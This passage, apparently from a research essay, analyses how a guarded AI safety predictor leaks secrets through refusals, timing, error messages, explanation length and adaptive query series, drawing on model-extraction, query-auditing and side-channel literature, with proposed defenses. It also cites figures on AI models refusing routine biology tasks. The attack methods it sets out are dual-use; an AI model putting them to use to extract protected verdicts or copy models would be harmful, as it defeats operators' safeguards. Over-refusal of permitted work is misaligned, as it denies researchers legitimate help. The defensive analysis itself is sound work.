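Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how well this worked against the commercial services of the time, which let customers send inputs to a hidden model and returned a label with a confidence score. Logistic regression, a common type of model, calculates the log-odds of its answer as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With d inputs there are d + 1 unknown numbers, and each exact probability gives one equation, so d + 1 random queries are usually enough to solve for all of them. On Amazon's service, they copied a model trained on the Digits data set in 70 seconds with 650 queries.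 The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, don't produce such equations. But the confidence score often differed from branch to branch, so Tramèr and colleagues used it to identify which branch an input had reached, much as the rival above used 0.31724 to recognize a design. On the service BigML, they copied one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013.

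They then tested rounding as a defense. For softmax models, which extend logistic regression to more than two labels, they rounded the probabilities to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack. BigML already gave only five, while Amazon gave 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries. For most decision trees that predicted categories, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, but for two of them the attack weakened only at two decimals. Rounding made no difference for trees that predicted numbers.

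Withholding the scores did not stop the copying either. The best method for softmax models was to train a rough copy, query the original on the inputs where the copy was least certain, and train the copy again. After an average of 26,000 queries, about 100 times as many as the equations had needed, copies made from labels alone matched the originals on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Those were small models. The general predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would be far harder to copy in full, but a rival might still copy its judgments about one narrow family of designs.

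Recent papers mostly agree that coarser output makes copying harder without preventing it. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) ranks the kinds of feedback a copier can get, with the raw output first and the bare label last. *DivQAT* (2025) calls truncated scores ineffective against the best attackers. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) reports successful copying with a limited number of queries that return only the predicted label.

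A defense can also look stronger than it is because nobody has adapted the attack to it. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, starts from a 2020 attack that recovers a network's internal weights from tiny changes in its output. Rounding the output to 32 bits, in steps of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, defeated that attack in all nine trials and changed the output by only about one part in ten billion.

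*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) presents a new attack for rounded outputs. It compares points far enough apart for the output to cross many rounding steps, but close enough for the network to behave like a straight line between them. The attack produced usable copies of the network in all six trials at 20 bits, five of six at 18 bits and one of six at 16 bits. Sixteen bits corresponds to steps of about 0.00003, so a probability with two or three decimals is much coarser. But in a preliminary test on a network with one more layer, the attack also gave useful results at 8 bits, which is roughly two decimals. The paper concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent this kind of attack.

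These experiments used tiny networks and let the attacker adjust each numerical input as finely as he liked. An attacker has much less control over an agent design made of code and text, so the exact bit counts probably don't carry over to a safety predictor. The history of the defense still gives operators a reason not to rely only on known attacks when they test rounding.

Companies that sell access to language models have also restricted the scores a model gives to every word or word fragment that could come next. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) notes that major models no longer accept the queries that had let attackers reconstruct the full list of scores. Other defenses change the scores. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) transforms them to remove information that helps someone copy the model, and *Caliber* (Wang, Wang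 and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise.

Many services show only the few highest scores. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this protects a model's abilities from being copied. They trained a small language model on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4% to 44.6%, and then tried to transfer the improvement to a copy of the original model. Training the copy on the top scores alone recovered 12% of the improvement, using the full list recovered 56%, and using the trained model's written solutions recovered 96%.

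Hiding scores therefore limited what the copier could learn from them, but the copier could still learn from the written solutions, which were the most useful source. A safety predictor that returns only a rounded number offers no written solutions to copy. It would lose this advantage if it also explained its reasoning.

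## What refusals, delays and explanations reveal

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in *Denials leak information* (2014) that refusals can reveal a secret completely. A refusal can look like the safest reply because it has no digits to round or categories to merge.

Suppose a database holds three different secret numbers, a, b and c. Someone asks for the largest and learns that it is 5, then asks for the larger of a and b. If that is also 5, the database can answer safely, because c could be any number below 5. If it is less than 5, then c must be 5, and answering would reveal this, so the database refuses. Because it refuses only in this case, the asker can conclude from the refusal that c is 5.

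### Auditing a series of questions

The software that decides which questions to answer is called an auditor. Simple rules, such as refusing any total that covers fewer than two people, are not enough. Deng (2010), in *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, gives an example using a table of sales commissions. The asker requests the total for domestic sales in the first quarter, which is 2,500, and then the same total without Alice, which is 1,700. Each total covers at least two people, but the difference between them is Alice's commission, 800.

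An auditor therefore has to check each new question against the answers it has already given. Kenthapadi (2006) found that several earlier auditors did this but did not account for what their refusals revealed. An attacker could have used some of these auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

A refusal can expose a secret when combined with a later answer. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example with three secret numbers between 0 and 100. The auditor must not let anyone narrow one of them down to about one unit. The asker requests the sum of the first two numbers and is refused. Only a sum very close to 0 or 200 would expose them, so both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. He then requests the sum of the second and third numbers. The auditor has kept no record of its refusal and answers 50. The second number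 can't be 99 or more, so the first two must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

### Refusals the asker could have predicted

Kenthapadi and colleagues solved this problem by requiring the auditor to decide whether to refuse without using the secret data or the answer it would give. Such an auditor is called simulatable. It uses only the questions so far, the answers it has already given and, where relevant, the public distribution from which the data came.

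An auditor's refusals reveal nothing new if an outsider with only this permitted information could always have predicted whether the auditor would refuse. Cryptographers use a similar test for zero-knowledge proofs. The database with the three numbers fails this test because an outsider who knows only that the largest is 5 can't tell whether the next question will get an answer. A simulatable auditor would always refuse that question, since an answer might expose c.

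The drawback is that it also refuses harmless questions. If each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the largest, answering would have been safe two times in three.

Deng describes a hospital database in which a larger share of refusals is unnecessary. The auditor has released the names and ages of six patients and, separately, a list of their diseases. Two of the six have cancer, and the other four have four different diseases. Someone then asks which diseases the patients aged 40 to 50, Bob and Clark, have. Ten of the 11 possible answers leave some doubt about which man has which disease. The other answer is that both have cancer, which would expose them both. Refusing only in that case would also expose them, so the auditor has to refuse whatever the truth is. If every way of matching patients to diseases is equally likely, 14 out of 15 of these refusals are unnecessary.

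Kenthapadi and colleagues found simulatable auditors for two kinds of question. One handles requests for the largest value in a group, where a breach means the asker learns some value exactly. The other handles sums and uses a looser definition, in which a breach means the probability that a value lies in some small interval has changed too much. The number of refusals depends partly on the size of the database. In *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing*, Nabar, Marthi and colleagues found that auditing sums over large databases leads to few refusals.

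Whether a design works is a yes-or-no fact, and such facts are much harder to protect. Shmatikov points out that any total of yes-or-no facts could expose everyone it covers. If someone asks how many of two designs work, an answer of "two" or "none" reveals whether each one works, though "one" leaves some doubt. Under the strict definition of a breach, a simulatable auditor must refuse every such question.

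The looser definition helps only a little. Suppose the asker picks two of the thousand designs at random. The true answer is "none" 96% of the time, and that answer is fairly harmless because it only raises his confidence that each design is a dud from 98% to 100%. But "one" would raise the chance that each design works from 2% to 50%. The auditor can't check which answer is true before deciding whether to respond, so it must either refuse all these questions or accept a 4% chance of a serious leak.

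Some later auditors recover lost answers by letting refusals reveal a little information. In the hospital example, the auditor could announce that it will refuse only when both men have cancer or when one has flu and the other gastritis. A refusal then leaves three possible diseases for each man and a 50% chance that he has cancer, the same chance that the answer "cancer and flu" would leave. The auditor can give the other nine answers, and the refusal serves the same purpose as a merged risk category.

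*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) instead describes an auditor that calculates everything each refusal reveals and treats it as known when judging the next question. In the example of the three numbers between 0 and 100, this auditor could refuse the second question because of what the first refusal revealed. The method also handles mixtures of sums, maximums and minimums. This accounting would be much harder for a general predictor, because an answer about an agent design can bear on many facts that nobody has listed.

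### When the Scientist AI withholds an answer

The Scientist AI has an auditor of its own, the guardrail that Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. Once the predictor has produced an estimate q, the surrounding software uses the predictor again to estimate the probability of a designated harm H, first if it releases q and then if it releases nothing. It withholds q if

logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | release nothing) ≥ α

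The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and α is a threshold that the operator chooses.

Suppose someone asks whether a design works, and H has a 1% chance of happening if he gets no answer. Answering "it works" would raise that chance to 3%, which roughly triples the odds and adds 1.12 to their natural logarithm, while answering "it doesn't work" would leave it at 1%. If α is 0.69, which corresponds to doubling the odds, the guardrail withholds "it works" and releases "it doesn't work".

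The decision to refuse depends on q, a number the asker is not supposed to know. If the asker submits all thousand designs and the predictor judges each one correctly, he gets 980 answers and 20 refusals, and the 20 refused designs are the ones that work. A refusal raises the chance that a design works from 2% to 100%, so it is more useful to him than the warning "dangerous", which raised it to 91%. In LawZero's toxin recipe example, silence would likewise mark the recipe as worth trying.

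This leak is an inference from the definitions in the paper, and it assumes that the asker knows the rule.

A more perceptive predictor would not fix the problem. If the predictor foresees that a rival will take silence to mean "it works", the estimated risk after silence is also 3%. Releasing the answer then adds no estimated risk, so the rule as written allows it. The comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, which is false if a refusal leaks information.

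An operator might try to remove q from the decision by having the guardrail refuse whenever any possible answer would be too harmful. This still leaks information, because the predictor's harm estimates also depend on its information about the design. If the design is a dud, even the false answer "it works" would do little damage, since the finished agent would achieve nothing. The guardrail would therefore let questions about duds through and refuse the rest.

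A simulatable guardrail has to estimate harm using only what the asker already knows. He can't tell the thousand designs apart, so the guardrail must treat them all the same way. If it averages over the possible answers, the risk from answering is 0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.04%. That is far below the threshold, so the guardrail would answer every question and reveal all 20 working designs. If it instead bases its decision on the worst possible answer, it must refuse all thousand questions.

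The guardrail's context can include a history of earlier queries, so an operator could have it check a question against previous refusals as well as previous answers, as Lu and colleagues do for databases.

### Silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why people with good news tend to disclose it. Their argument applies when someone can withhold a fact but can't lie about it.

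Suppose five developers each have a certified risk estimate for their own agent, and the estimates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each wants the public to think its agent is safe. If all five keep quiet, the public can only assume the average, 30%, so the developers at 10% and 20% do better by publishing. The silent ones now average 40%, which gives the developer at 30% a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 45%, so the one at 40% publishes too. Only the developer at 50% is still silent, and the public can infer its estimate from that silence.

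Economists call this process unravelling, and it means that a right to keep safety verdicts private may protect nobody. If dangerous agents also tend to be the capable ones, a rival would know from a developer's silence whose agent to copy. In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model of certification, a certification fee stopped the unravelling partway.

Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, gave another reason in 1985 why silence need not unravel: the silent party may have nothing to report. If we add ten developers who never asked for an estimate and can't prove it, and whose agents have an average risk of 30%, the developers at 10%, 20% and 30% still publish. But the developers at 40% and 50% can't be told apart from those ten if they stay silent, and the average risk for all 12 is (40 + 50 + 10 × 30) / 12 = 32.5%. Silence is now weak evidence of danger instead of proof, and the developer at 40%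 would only harm itself by publishing.

Refusals from the Scientist AI are less ambiguous. According to Bengio and colleagues, the predictor always returns a number, and only the software around it withholds one. An asker who knows this can rule out the lack of an estimate as the reason for a refusal.

Their paper describes one situation in which the software might have no suitable answer. Publishing a forecast can change the event it is about, such as a market price, and sometimes no number would still be right once published. If an operator also stayed silent in those cases, refusals would have an innocent explanation. That explanation wouldn't be convincing for agent designs, though, because publishing a probability doesn't change whether a design works.

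People are tempted to read something into silence even when they know the reasons for the rule behind it. American courts tell jurors in criminal trials not to hold a defendant's silence against him, which suggests that jurors would naturally do so. Shmatikov's slides on auditing quote two famous refusals to testify, by Oliver North in the Iran-Contra affair and by David Duncan, a former auditor of Enron.

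### Refusing without giving a hint

The simplest remedy is a public rule that covers a whole topic. For example, an operator could announce that the predictor never estimates whether a design works. Anyone can then predict the refusal, so it reveals nothing. The operator can make exceptions if the asker could have predicted them too. Answering "no" for an empty file does no harm, since everyone knows an empty file won't work.

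A topic rule is crude, however, and honest researchers bear the burden, which can be large. In a recent biology test of current AI models, researchers gave 16 combinations of models and agent software 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones.

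When a system refuses dangerous and harmless tasks equally often, nobody can tell from a refusal which kind of task it was. Such refusals also protect no better than refusing at random. Most of the refusals in the test came from filters that AI companies apply before a model starts to reason about the task. Models with room to reason showed some potential to spot more of the real threats. That would be better for honest biologists, but it could also make each refusal a more reliable sign that the request had touched on something dangerous.

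Refusing at random can blur that sign. Suppose the predictor always refuses to say whether a design works if it does, and also refuses for a random share of the duds:

| Share of duds refused | Refusals per 1,000 designs | Chance that a refused design works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 118 | 17% |
| 49% | 500 | 4% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 2% |

The operator has to refuse half of all questions to keep a refusal from more than doubling the chance that a design works. This follows from the limit on rare replies.

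As with coin flips that break ties, the operator must make the random choice only once per design. Otherwise, the asker can repeat the question to find out whether the design probably works. In the third row of the table, a dud has only a 0.08% chance of being refused ten times in a row, whereas a working design is always refused. After ten refusals, the chance that the design works is about 96%.

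Inspectors who act on tips face the same tension between hiding a signal and using it. If a regulator audits a company right after an employee reports it, the company may guess that somebody talked. Richter (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, proposes randomizing which companies are audited so that an audit gives little evidence of a report. In simulations, this did substantially better than randomized response, an older technique that adds randomness to individual answers. But any such guarantee limits how useful the reports can be. If a report may change the chance of an audit by at most five percentage points, the regulator can catch the reported company at most five points more often than if it ignored reports.

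In a Glomar response, a US agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist when revealing whether they exist would itself disclose a secret. The term comes from a 1975 request by the journalist Harriet Phillippi, who asked the CIA for records of its attempts to keep the press from reporting on the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that any such records existed. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that an agency giving this reply must justify it publicly in as much detail as it can.

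A Glomar response ("neither confirm nor deny") works only if the agency also gives it when there are no records. Otherwise people would learn to read it as "yes". It also fails once the information is already public. In 2013 the same appeals court rejected the CIA's Glomar response about drone strikes, because officials' public statements had already made it implausible that the agency had no interest in the subject.

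An operator would need a reply of this kind for questions about other users, such as whether anyone has already submitted a design like the asker's. "Yes" would reveal that a competitor is working on the same idea, and so would "I can't discuss that" if the predictor said "no" whenever that was true.

OpenAI moved away from plain refusals with GPT-5 in August 2025, when it introduced a training method called safe completions. Its earlier models had learned either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, rewarding helpfulness and penalizing content that breaks the safety policy, with larger penalties for more serious violations. A question about a dual-use topic may then get a general explanation without the details that would help someone do harm.

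A partial answer is usually better for an honest asker than silence, but the amount of detail can itself reveal whether a design works. If a predictor gave a full analysis of every dud and only a general outline of designs that work, the outline would be as revealing as a refusal. The operator should therefore decide how much detail to release based on the question alone. When asked about danger, the predictor could give the conditional risk for every design.

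### Delays and error messages

Two refusals with identical wording can still take different amounts of time. Delay and length are examples of side channels, which carry information through how an answer arrives rather than through what it says.

In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that attackers could break otherwise sound encryption by timing it. In many programs of the time, how long a computer took to decrypt a message or sign a document depended on the digits of its secret key. Someone who timed enough of these calculations could work out the key statistically. Programmers now try to write such code so that its running time doesn't depend on the key.

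The Scientist AI's response times can vary because its predictor can either return a quick estimate directly or first average over several sets of explanatory statements, which takes longer. Suppose the quick method dismisses 960 of the 980 duds in two seconds, while the other 20 duds and the 20 working designs need a minute. An asker who waits a minute knows that his design has a 50% chance of working, even if the predictor gives every design the same reply.

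The operator can prevent response times from leaking information by sending every reply after the same fixed delay. If a few designs take hours to assess, every asker then has to wait hours. Cutting those cases off with a message such as "out of time" would bring the leak back, because the message would appear only for certain designs. It would be safer to release the predictor's current estimate at the deadline, even if it is less accurate.

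Delays can also reveal the reason for a refusal. If a topic filter works instantly and the guardrail needs a minute to assess the harm, an asker who is refused after a minute can infer that the question passed the filter and that something in the predicted answer was dangerous.

Error messages can do similar damage. Many encryption systems handle messages in blocks of fixed length and fill up the last block with padding in an agreed pattern. Servers used to report an error when they decrypted a message and found malformed padding. In 2002 the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker who could submit altered messages and watch for this error could recover the entire content of an encrypted message without the key, even though the error concerned only the padding. Each reply carried at most one bit, but that bit depended on the decrypted text, and a program can collect thousands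 of replies.

Returning the same error for every fault did not fully solve the problem, because servers still took slightly different times to detect different faults. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson used such timing differences to revive the attack against TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic.

A safety predictor can leak information through routine errors too. An asker who gets the message "this code doesn't run" learns that his design doesn't work, and can fix it and try again. To prevent this, a public program should check every submission before it reaches the predictor. The asker could run the same program himself, so he learns nothing from its errors that he couldn't have found out alone. Errors inside the predictor should produce the same reply as an ordinary refusal, after the same delay.

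### Length and explanations

The length of an answer can reveal its content even to people who can't read it. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that someone watching encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot could often tell whether the conversation was about a particular topic. The encryption hid the words, but chatbots usually send answers a few words at a time, and the size and timing of each piece were visible. A competitor watching a laboratory's connection to a safety predictor might learn which verdicts the laboratory had received in the same way.

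The length of redacted text can also reveal capability. Suppose the predictor writes a report on each design and the operator blacks out everything about capability. Ten blacked-out pages suggest a more capable design than three blacked-out lines do. If the hidden passage can be anywhere from 1 to 1,000 words long, its length can carry up to 10 bits, ten times as much as a verdict with two possible answers. Deleting the passages and closing the gaps helps only if the report's total length no longer depends on them, so a fixed form with the same fields for every design is safer.

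An explanation can carry far more information than a verdict. A hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could in principle carry about 1,300 bits. Most of that is grammar and repetition, and little of the rest need concern capability. But counting the possible replies doesn't give a useful limit on the leak, as it does for a short list of verdicts.

The Scientist AI's explanation would be the list of facts its Explainer suggested. For a dangerous design, the list might include "the new memory system lets the agent carry out plans over several months". A safety researcher could use that statement to check whether the warning makes sense, but a rival could also use it to decide which part of the design to keep.

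One compromise is to give the asker only the verdict and give the full record, including the explanation, to a small group of inspectors who have no interest in building the agent and can report mistakes. This protects the details as long as the inspectors keep them secret and their reports don't reveal them. If the inspectors comment only on surprising cases, the existence of a comment is a clue, so they should report on a random sample or on every case.

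Explaining a refusal is even riskier than explaining a verdict. A refusal such as "We can't answer because this design would probably work" reveals the prediction it should withhold. If an operator gives three different reasons for refusing, an asker will soon learn which one goes with a promising design. An operator can safely quote a public rule, since the asker could have looked it up, but any reason that depends on the predictor's findings leaks more information.

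Some explanation may still be necessary, because people rarely accept important decisions without reasons. American lenders who turn down a loan must tell the applicant the main reasons, or how to get them, and many choose the reasons from a standard list. An operator could likewise choose one reason for each warning from a standard list. If the list has 16 reasons, this adds at most 4 bits of information to each warning.

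Four bits can still be enough to remove the last doubt about whether a design works. Among the thousand designs, the warning "dangerous" covers ten that work and the one dud that copies itself, so a rival who sees only the warning has a 91% chance of holding a working design. If the predictor adds the reason "copies itself" for the dud and "could evade its operators" for the other ten, a rival who sees the second reason can be certain that his design works.

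## Verdicts as a guide for search: many questions in a row

A rival who gets only a small hint from each answer can collect many hints. He can also use each answer to choose his next question, as he did when he searched for the border between two risk categories. An operator who wants to limit leakage therefore has to consider the whole series of questions, including those from different people.

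### Counting transcripts

A transcript is the complete list of replies an asker receives. If every question has k possible replies, n questions have kⁿ possible transcripts. The series works like a single answer with kⁿ possible replies, so it can multiply the asker's chance of a correct guess by at most kⁿ, which is n × log₂ k bits.

Choosing the questions cleverly doesn't raise this limit. The asker's plan determines his first question, and the plan and the replies so far determine each later one, so anyone who knows the plan can reconstruct the whole exchange from the replies alone. But a good plan can get much closer to the limit than a bad one.

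The limit rises quickly. Thirty yes-or-no answers could let an attacker find an encryption key they had a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 designs is dangerous. The asker picks 512 of them and asks whether the dangerous one is in that group. Either reply leaves 512 candidates, the next reply leaves 256, and after ten questions only one is left.

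He can also write all ten questions in advance. He numbers the designs from 0 to 1,023 in binary, which takes ten digits. The first question covers every design whose first digit is 1, the second covers every design whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten replies give the digits of the dangerous design's number. Ten people could therefore ask one question each and combine the replies.

The same method works on the thousand designs from the earlier example, 11 of which are dangerous. Ten questions about groups lead to one dangerous design, which has a 91% chance of working. The asker can then set that design aside and repeat the search, finding all 11 with 110 questions. No method using yes-or-no answers can guarantee finding all 11 with fewer than 85 questions, because there are about 2^84.3 ways to choose 11 designs from 1,000.

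Refusing questions about groups makes the search slower. Here is how a rival who can build only one design does if he asks about one design at a time and stops at the first warning:

| Designs he may ask about | Chance that he builds a working design |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 89% |

The refusal also has to cover groups disguised as a single program. An asker could submit one program that starts 500 different agents at once, and that program is dangerous if any of the agents is.

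Limiting each reply to two values isn't enough to stop a search. Terauchi and Antonopoulos, in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, describe a program that holds an n-bit secret and reveals through its running time whichever bit the user's input selects. The program has only two possible running times, but a user can recover the whole secret with n questions. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so a check of the capacity of a single answer would miss the problem.

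### Askers who cannot choose their questions

The limit is much lower for someone who can't control what a system is working on. Programmers often protect encryption against timing attacks by blinding, which means scrambling each message with a random number before applying the secret key and undoing the effect afterwards. An attacker can still time the calculation but no longer controls which numbers go into it.

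*A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) combines blinding with bucketing, which delays replies so that they arrive only at a few set times. It bounds the leakage from n observations by the number of distinct possible observations times log₂(n + 1).

This works because, when the inputs are random, the attacker learns nothing from the order of the observations, only from how often each value came up. Each of these tallies is a number from 0 to n, so it has n + 1 possible values. With three possible observations, there are at most (n + 1)³ combinations of tallies.

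For three possible replies and 20 questions, the two limits are:

- 20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 31.7 bits if the asker chooses the questions;
- 3 × log₂ 21 ≈ 13.2 bits if he can't.

The three tallies must also add up to 20, which leaves only 231 combinations, or 7.9 bits. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, proved tighter bounds than earlier work and expressed them in terms of the attacker's chance of guessing the key in one try.

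The gap widens as the secret gets longer. If each reply has three possible values, an attacker who chooses his questions needs at least 81 replies to be sure of a 128-bit key. An attacker who can't choose them needs at least 7 trillion, by Köpf and Dürmuth's bound. But Backes and Köpf (2008), in *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks*, found that blinding only slows the leak of information about the secret, and that all of it still gets out eventually.

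A safety operator could use this by choosing the questions. For example, the operator could run a submitted design through 20 secret, randomly drawn test situations and report "low", "medium" or "high" for each. The asker then learns only how many of each rating the design received.

The asker regains control once he can submit a second design of his choice. Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove that bucketing gives security when the timing doesn't depend on anything the attacker enters and the system's ordinary replies are also secure. A safety verdict has to depend on the design the asker enters, so the lower limit mostly applies to eavesdroppers. Backes and Köpf likewise distinguish attackers who choose each message based on earlier results from those who can neither see nor control the messages. Even an eavesdropper can learn from the order of the verdicts if a laboratory's designs improve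 over time.

### How many questions a search needs

The same reasoning can give the minimum number of questions an asker needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose that an attacker on a language model needs at least log₂(1/ε) / I questions, where I is the number of bits each reply leaks about the secret and ε is the failure probability the attacker accepts.

The formula is wrong for a yes-or-no secret. Suppose a design has an even chance of working and the predictor truthfully says whether it does. The reply leaks one bit, which is the whole secret, so one question is enough for any ε, whereas the formula requires ten when ε = 0.1%.

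The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking errors to remaining uncertainty, gives the number of bits the replies must supply. For a yes-or-no secret, that number is at most one, however small ε is. The proof replaces this number with log₂(1/ε), which has no upper limit. Greater certainty takes more questions when every reply is noisy, but that doesn't follow from the number of bits alone.

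Kaneko and Baldwin also give a version for secrets with K possible values, and this one can be made sound. Suppose all K designs are equally likely to be the one the asker wants, so he starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty. After his questions, he names a design and is wrong with probability ε. His remaining uncertainty has two parts:

- whether his guess is right, which is at most 1 bit;
- which other design is correct if he is wrong, which is at most log₂ K bits and matters only a fraction ε of the time.

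The replies must therefore have supplied at least log₂ K − 1 − ε × log₂ K bits. Let C be the most mutual information that one reply can carry under any prior. Using this maximum is what makes the result hold for an asker who adapts his questions, because his beliefs change after every reply. The number of questions N then satisfies

N ≥ ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) / C

For 1,024 designs, a 10% error rate and yes-or-no answers, this gives (0.9 × 10 − 1) / 1 = 8 questions.

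Counting transcripts gives a higher minimum here. Nine yes-or-no answers can produce only 512 different transcripts, so the asker can be right at most half the time and needs ten questions to be right 90% of the time. The formula is more useful when replies are unreliable. If each reply is wrong 11% of the time, C is about half a bit and the formula's minimum doubles to 16, while the number of possible transcripts stays the same.

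Kaneko and Baldwin also measured attacks on seven language models. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only a model's answers, but a few dozen when they also saw its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning mainly helped attackers who adapted their queries to earlier replies. An operator who shows the predictor's explanations might greatly shorten a search, although agent designs may behave differently from these attacks.

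### When the safety score is the target

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a case in which a safety score guided a search for dangerous molecules. The software used in the study proposes new molecules and scores them. It normally rewards expected medical effect and penalizes predicted toxicity, so the toxicity predictor acts as a filter.

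To test how someone might misuse the software, Urbina and colleagues changed little more than the direction of the search, rewarding toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within hours, the software had proposed thousands of molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of the molecules, and a prediction is far from a usable weapon.

An agent design's danger is only a clue that the design works. Someone who wants a poison, however, is looking for toxicity itself, so no answer format could give an accurate toxicity verdict and hide the capability. Removing the numbers wouldn't have helped much either, since comparisons can also guide a search.

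Urbina and colleagues had their own copy of the predictor, so nobody could limit their questions. They suggested that developers offer such models through an online interface, which lets the owner keep some control over how the models are used. The operator still has to decide which questions to answer.

### Question caps and rephrased questions

The simplest control is a cap on the number of questions. With five yes-or-no questions, an asker can multiply his chance of a correct guess by at most 32. This protects well if he is looking for one design among thousands, but it doesn't stop a designer who only wants to know whether his own design works. Rakotonirina and Köpf, in *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks*, draw the same distinction for timing attacks, where one measurement may reveal a secret with few possible values but an encryption key usually takes many.

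Colluding accounts can get around a cap on questions per account. Two accounts with five questions each can find the one dangerous design among 1,024, and they don't need to coordinate while they ask, because all ten questions can be written in advance. The labs that copied Claude's skills used about 24,000 accounts, which could collect up to 120,000 bits at five yes-or-no questions each.

A cap on questions about each family of designs would work better, because it counts everyone's questions together. It still depends on software that recognizes related designs, and a rival could use up the cap to block an honest laboratory.

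An asker can also reword the same question. Suppose "high" begins at a risk of 10% and the wording shifts the predictor's estimate by up to one percentage point. A design at 9.7% is then rated "high" under some wordings, and a design at 5% under none. By trying 20 wordings, the asker can learn that a design is close to the border and roughly how close.

As with random refusals, the operator can prevent this by storing the first reply for each design and repeating it. Rephrasing then gives the asker no new transcripts. All accounts must share the same stored replies, or colluding askers could compare several first replies. The stored reply also has to take as long as a new one, because a quick answer would reveal that someone else had already submitted the design. These measures don't affect an asker who submits designs that really are different.

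### Answers only on complete designs

Suppose an agent has ten parts with four options for each, and only one of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible designs works. If the predictor assesses each part separately, the asker can find the working design with at most 30 questions, three for each part. If the predictor accepts only complete designs, and its verdict changes only when all ten parts are right, the asker may need about a million questions.

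Terauchi and Antonopoulos analyze a login program with a similar weakness. It compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch, so an attacker can tell from its running time how many leading bits are correct. A 20-bit password has about a million possible values, but an attacker who times the program can find it in 20 tries. If the program rounds its running time up to the next multiple of ten steps, the attacker has to get about ten more bits right before seeing a change, and so needs on the order of a thousand guesses.

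Accepting only complete designs, like that rounding, is meant to hide partial progress, but it fails if the verdict responds to each part. Rakotonirina and Köpf show that an attacker who can vary the timing of one component while keeping the others constant can attack the components one at a time. The number of measurements then grows in proportion to the number of components instead of exponentially.

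An asker can do this with complete designs by keeping nine parts the same and changing the tenth. If every correct part makes the agent slightly more dangerous, he first looks for a design just below a category border. One more correct part then changes the verdict to "high", so he can test each part in turn.

Collusion doesn't break this defense, but it does divide the work. A thousand accounts could test all million designs with about 1,050 questions each.

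### Fewer transcripts from the same number of questions

An operator can also limit how a series of questions proceeds. Statistical offices face a related problem when outsiders want to check results against confidential records. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that unrestricted checks let someone reconstruct the protected data, and that one method needs about half as many queries as there are records.

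Opoku and Banahene also describe a narrow exception, in which the office lists in advance the M paths that the checks may take. The margin of error then has to grow only slightly, because it depends on the logarithm of M. With 35 planned checks and a 5% chance of error, allowing 100 paths instead of one widens the margin by about 28%.

Their concern is whether the results stay reliable, but the same kind of counting applies to leakage. If a rule allows only M transcripts, the series can leak at most log₂ M bits. For example, an operator could end a series of 20 questions at the first "dangerous" verdict. That verdict can come at any of the 20 questions or not at all, so there are 21 possible transcripts, and the limit falls from 20 bits to 4.4.

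This large reduction makes no difference to the rival who can build only one design. He would have stopped at the first warning anyway, so his chance of success after 20 questions is still about 20%. The careful researcher, who wanted verdicts on all 20 designs, loses those that would have come after the first warning.

### The Ladder mechanism

Machine learning competitions have long faced this kind of search. Contestants submit predictions for a set of hidden answers, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. In principle, a contestant can use the scores to work out the hidden answers without building a good model.

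Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, shows how an attacker can use repeated scores to guide a search for 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random sets of guesses, each about half right. He keeps those that score slightly above 50%, reverses those that score below it, and combines them by majority vote. Within 1,000 submissions, his score rises from 50% to about 80%, although his guesses would do no better than chance on new data.

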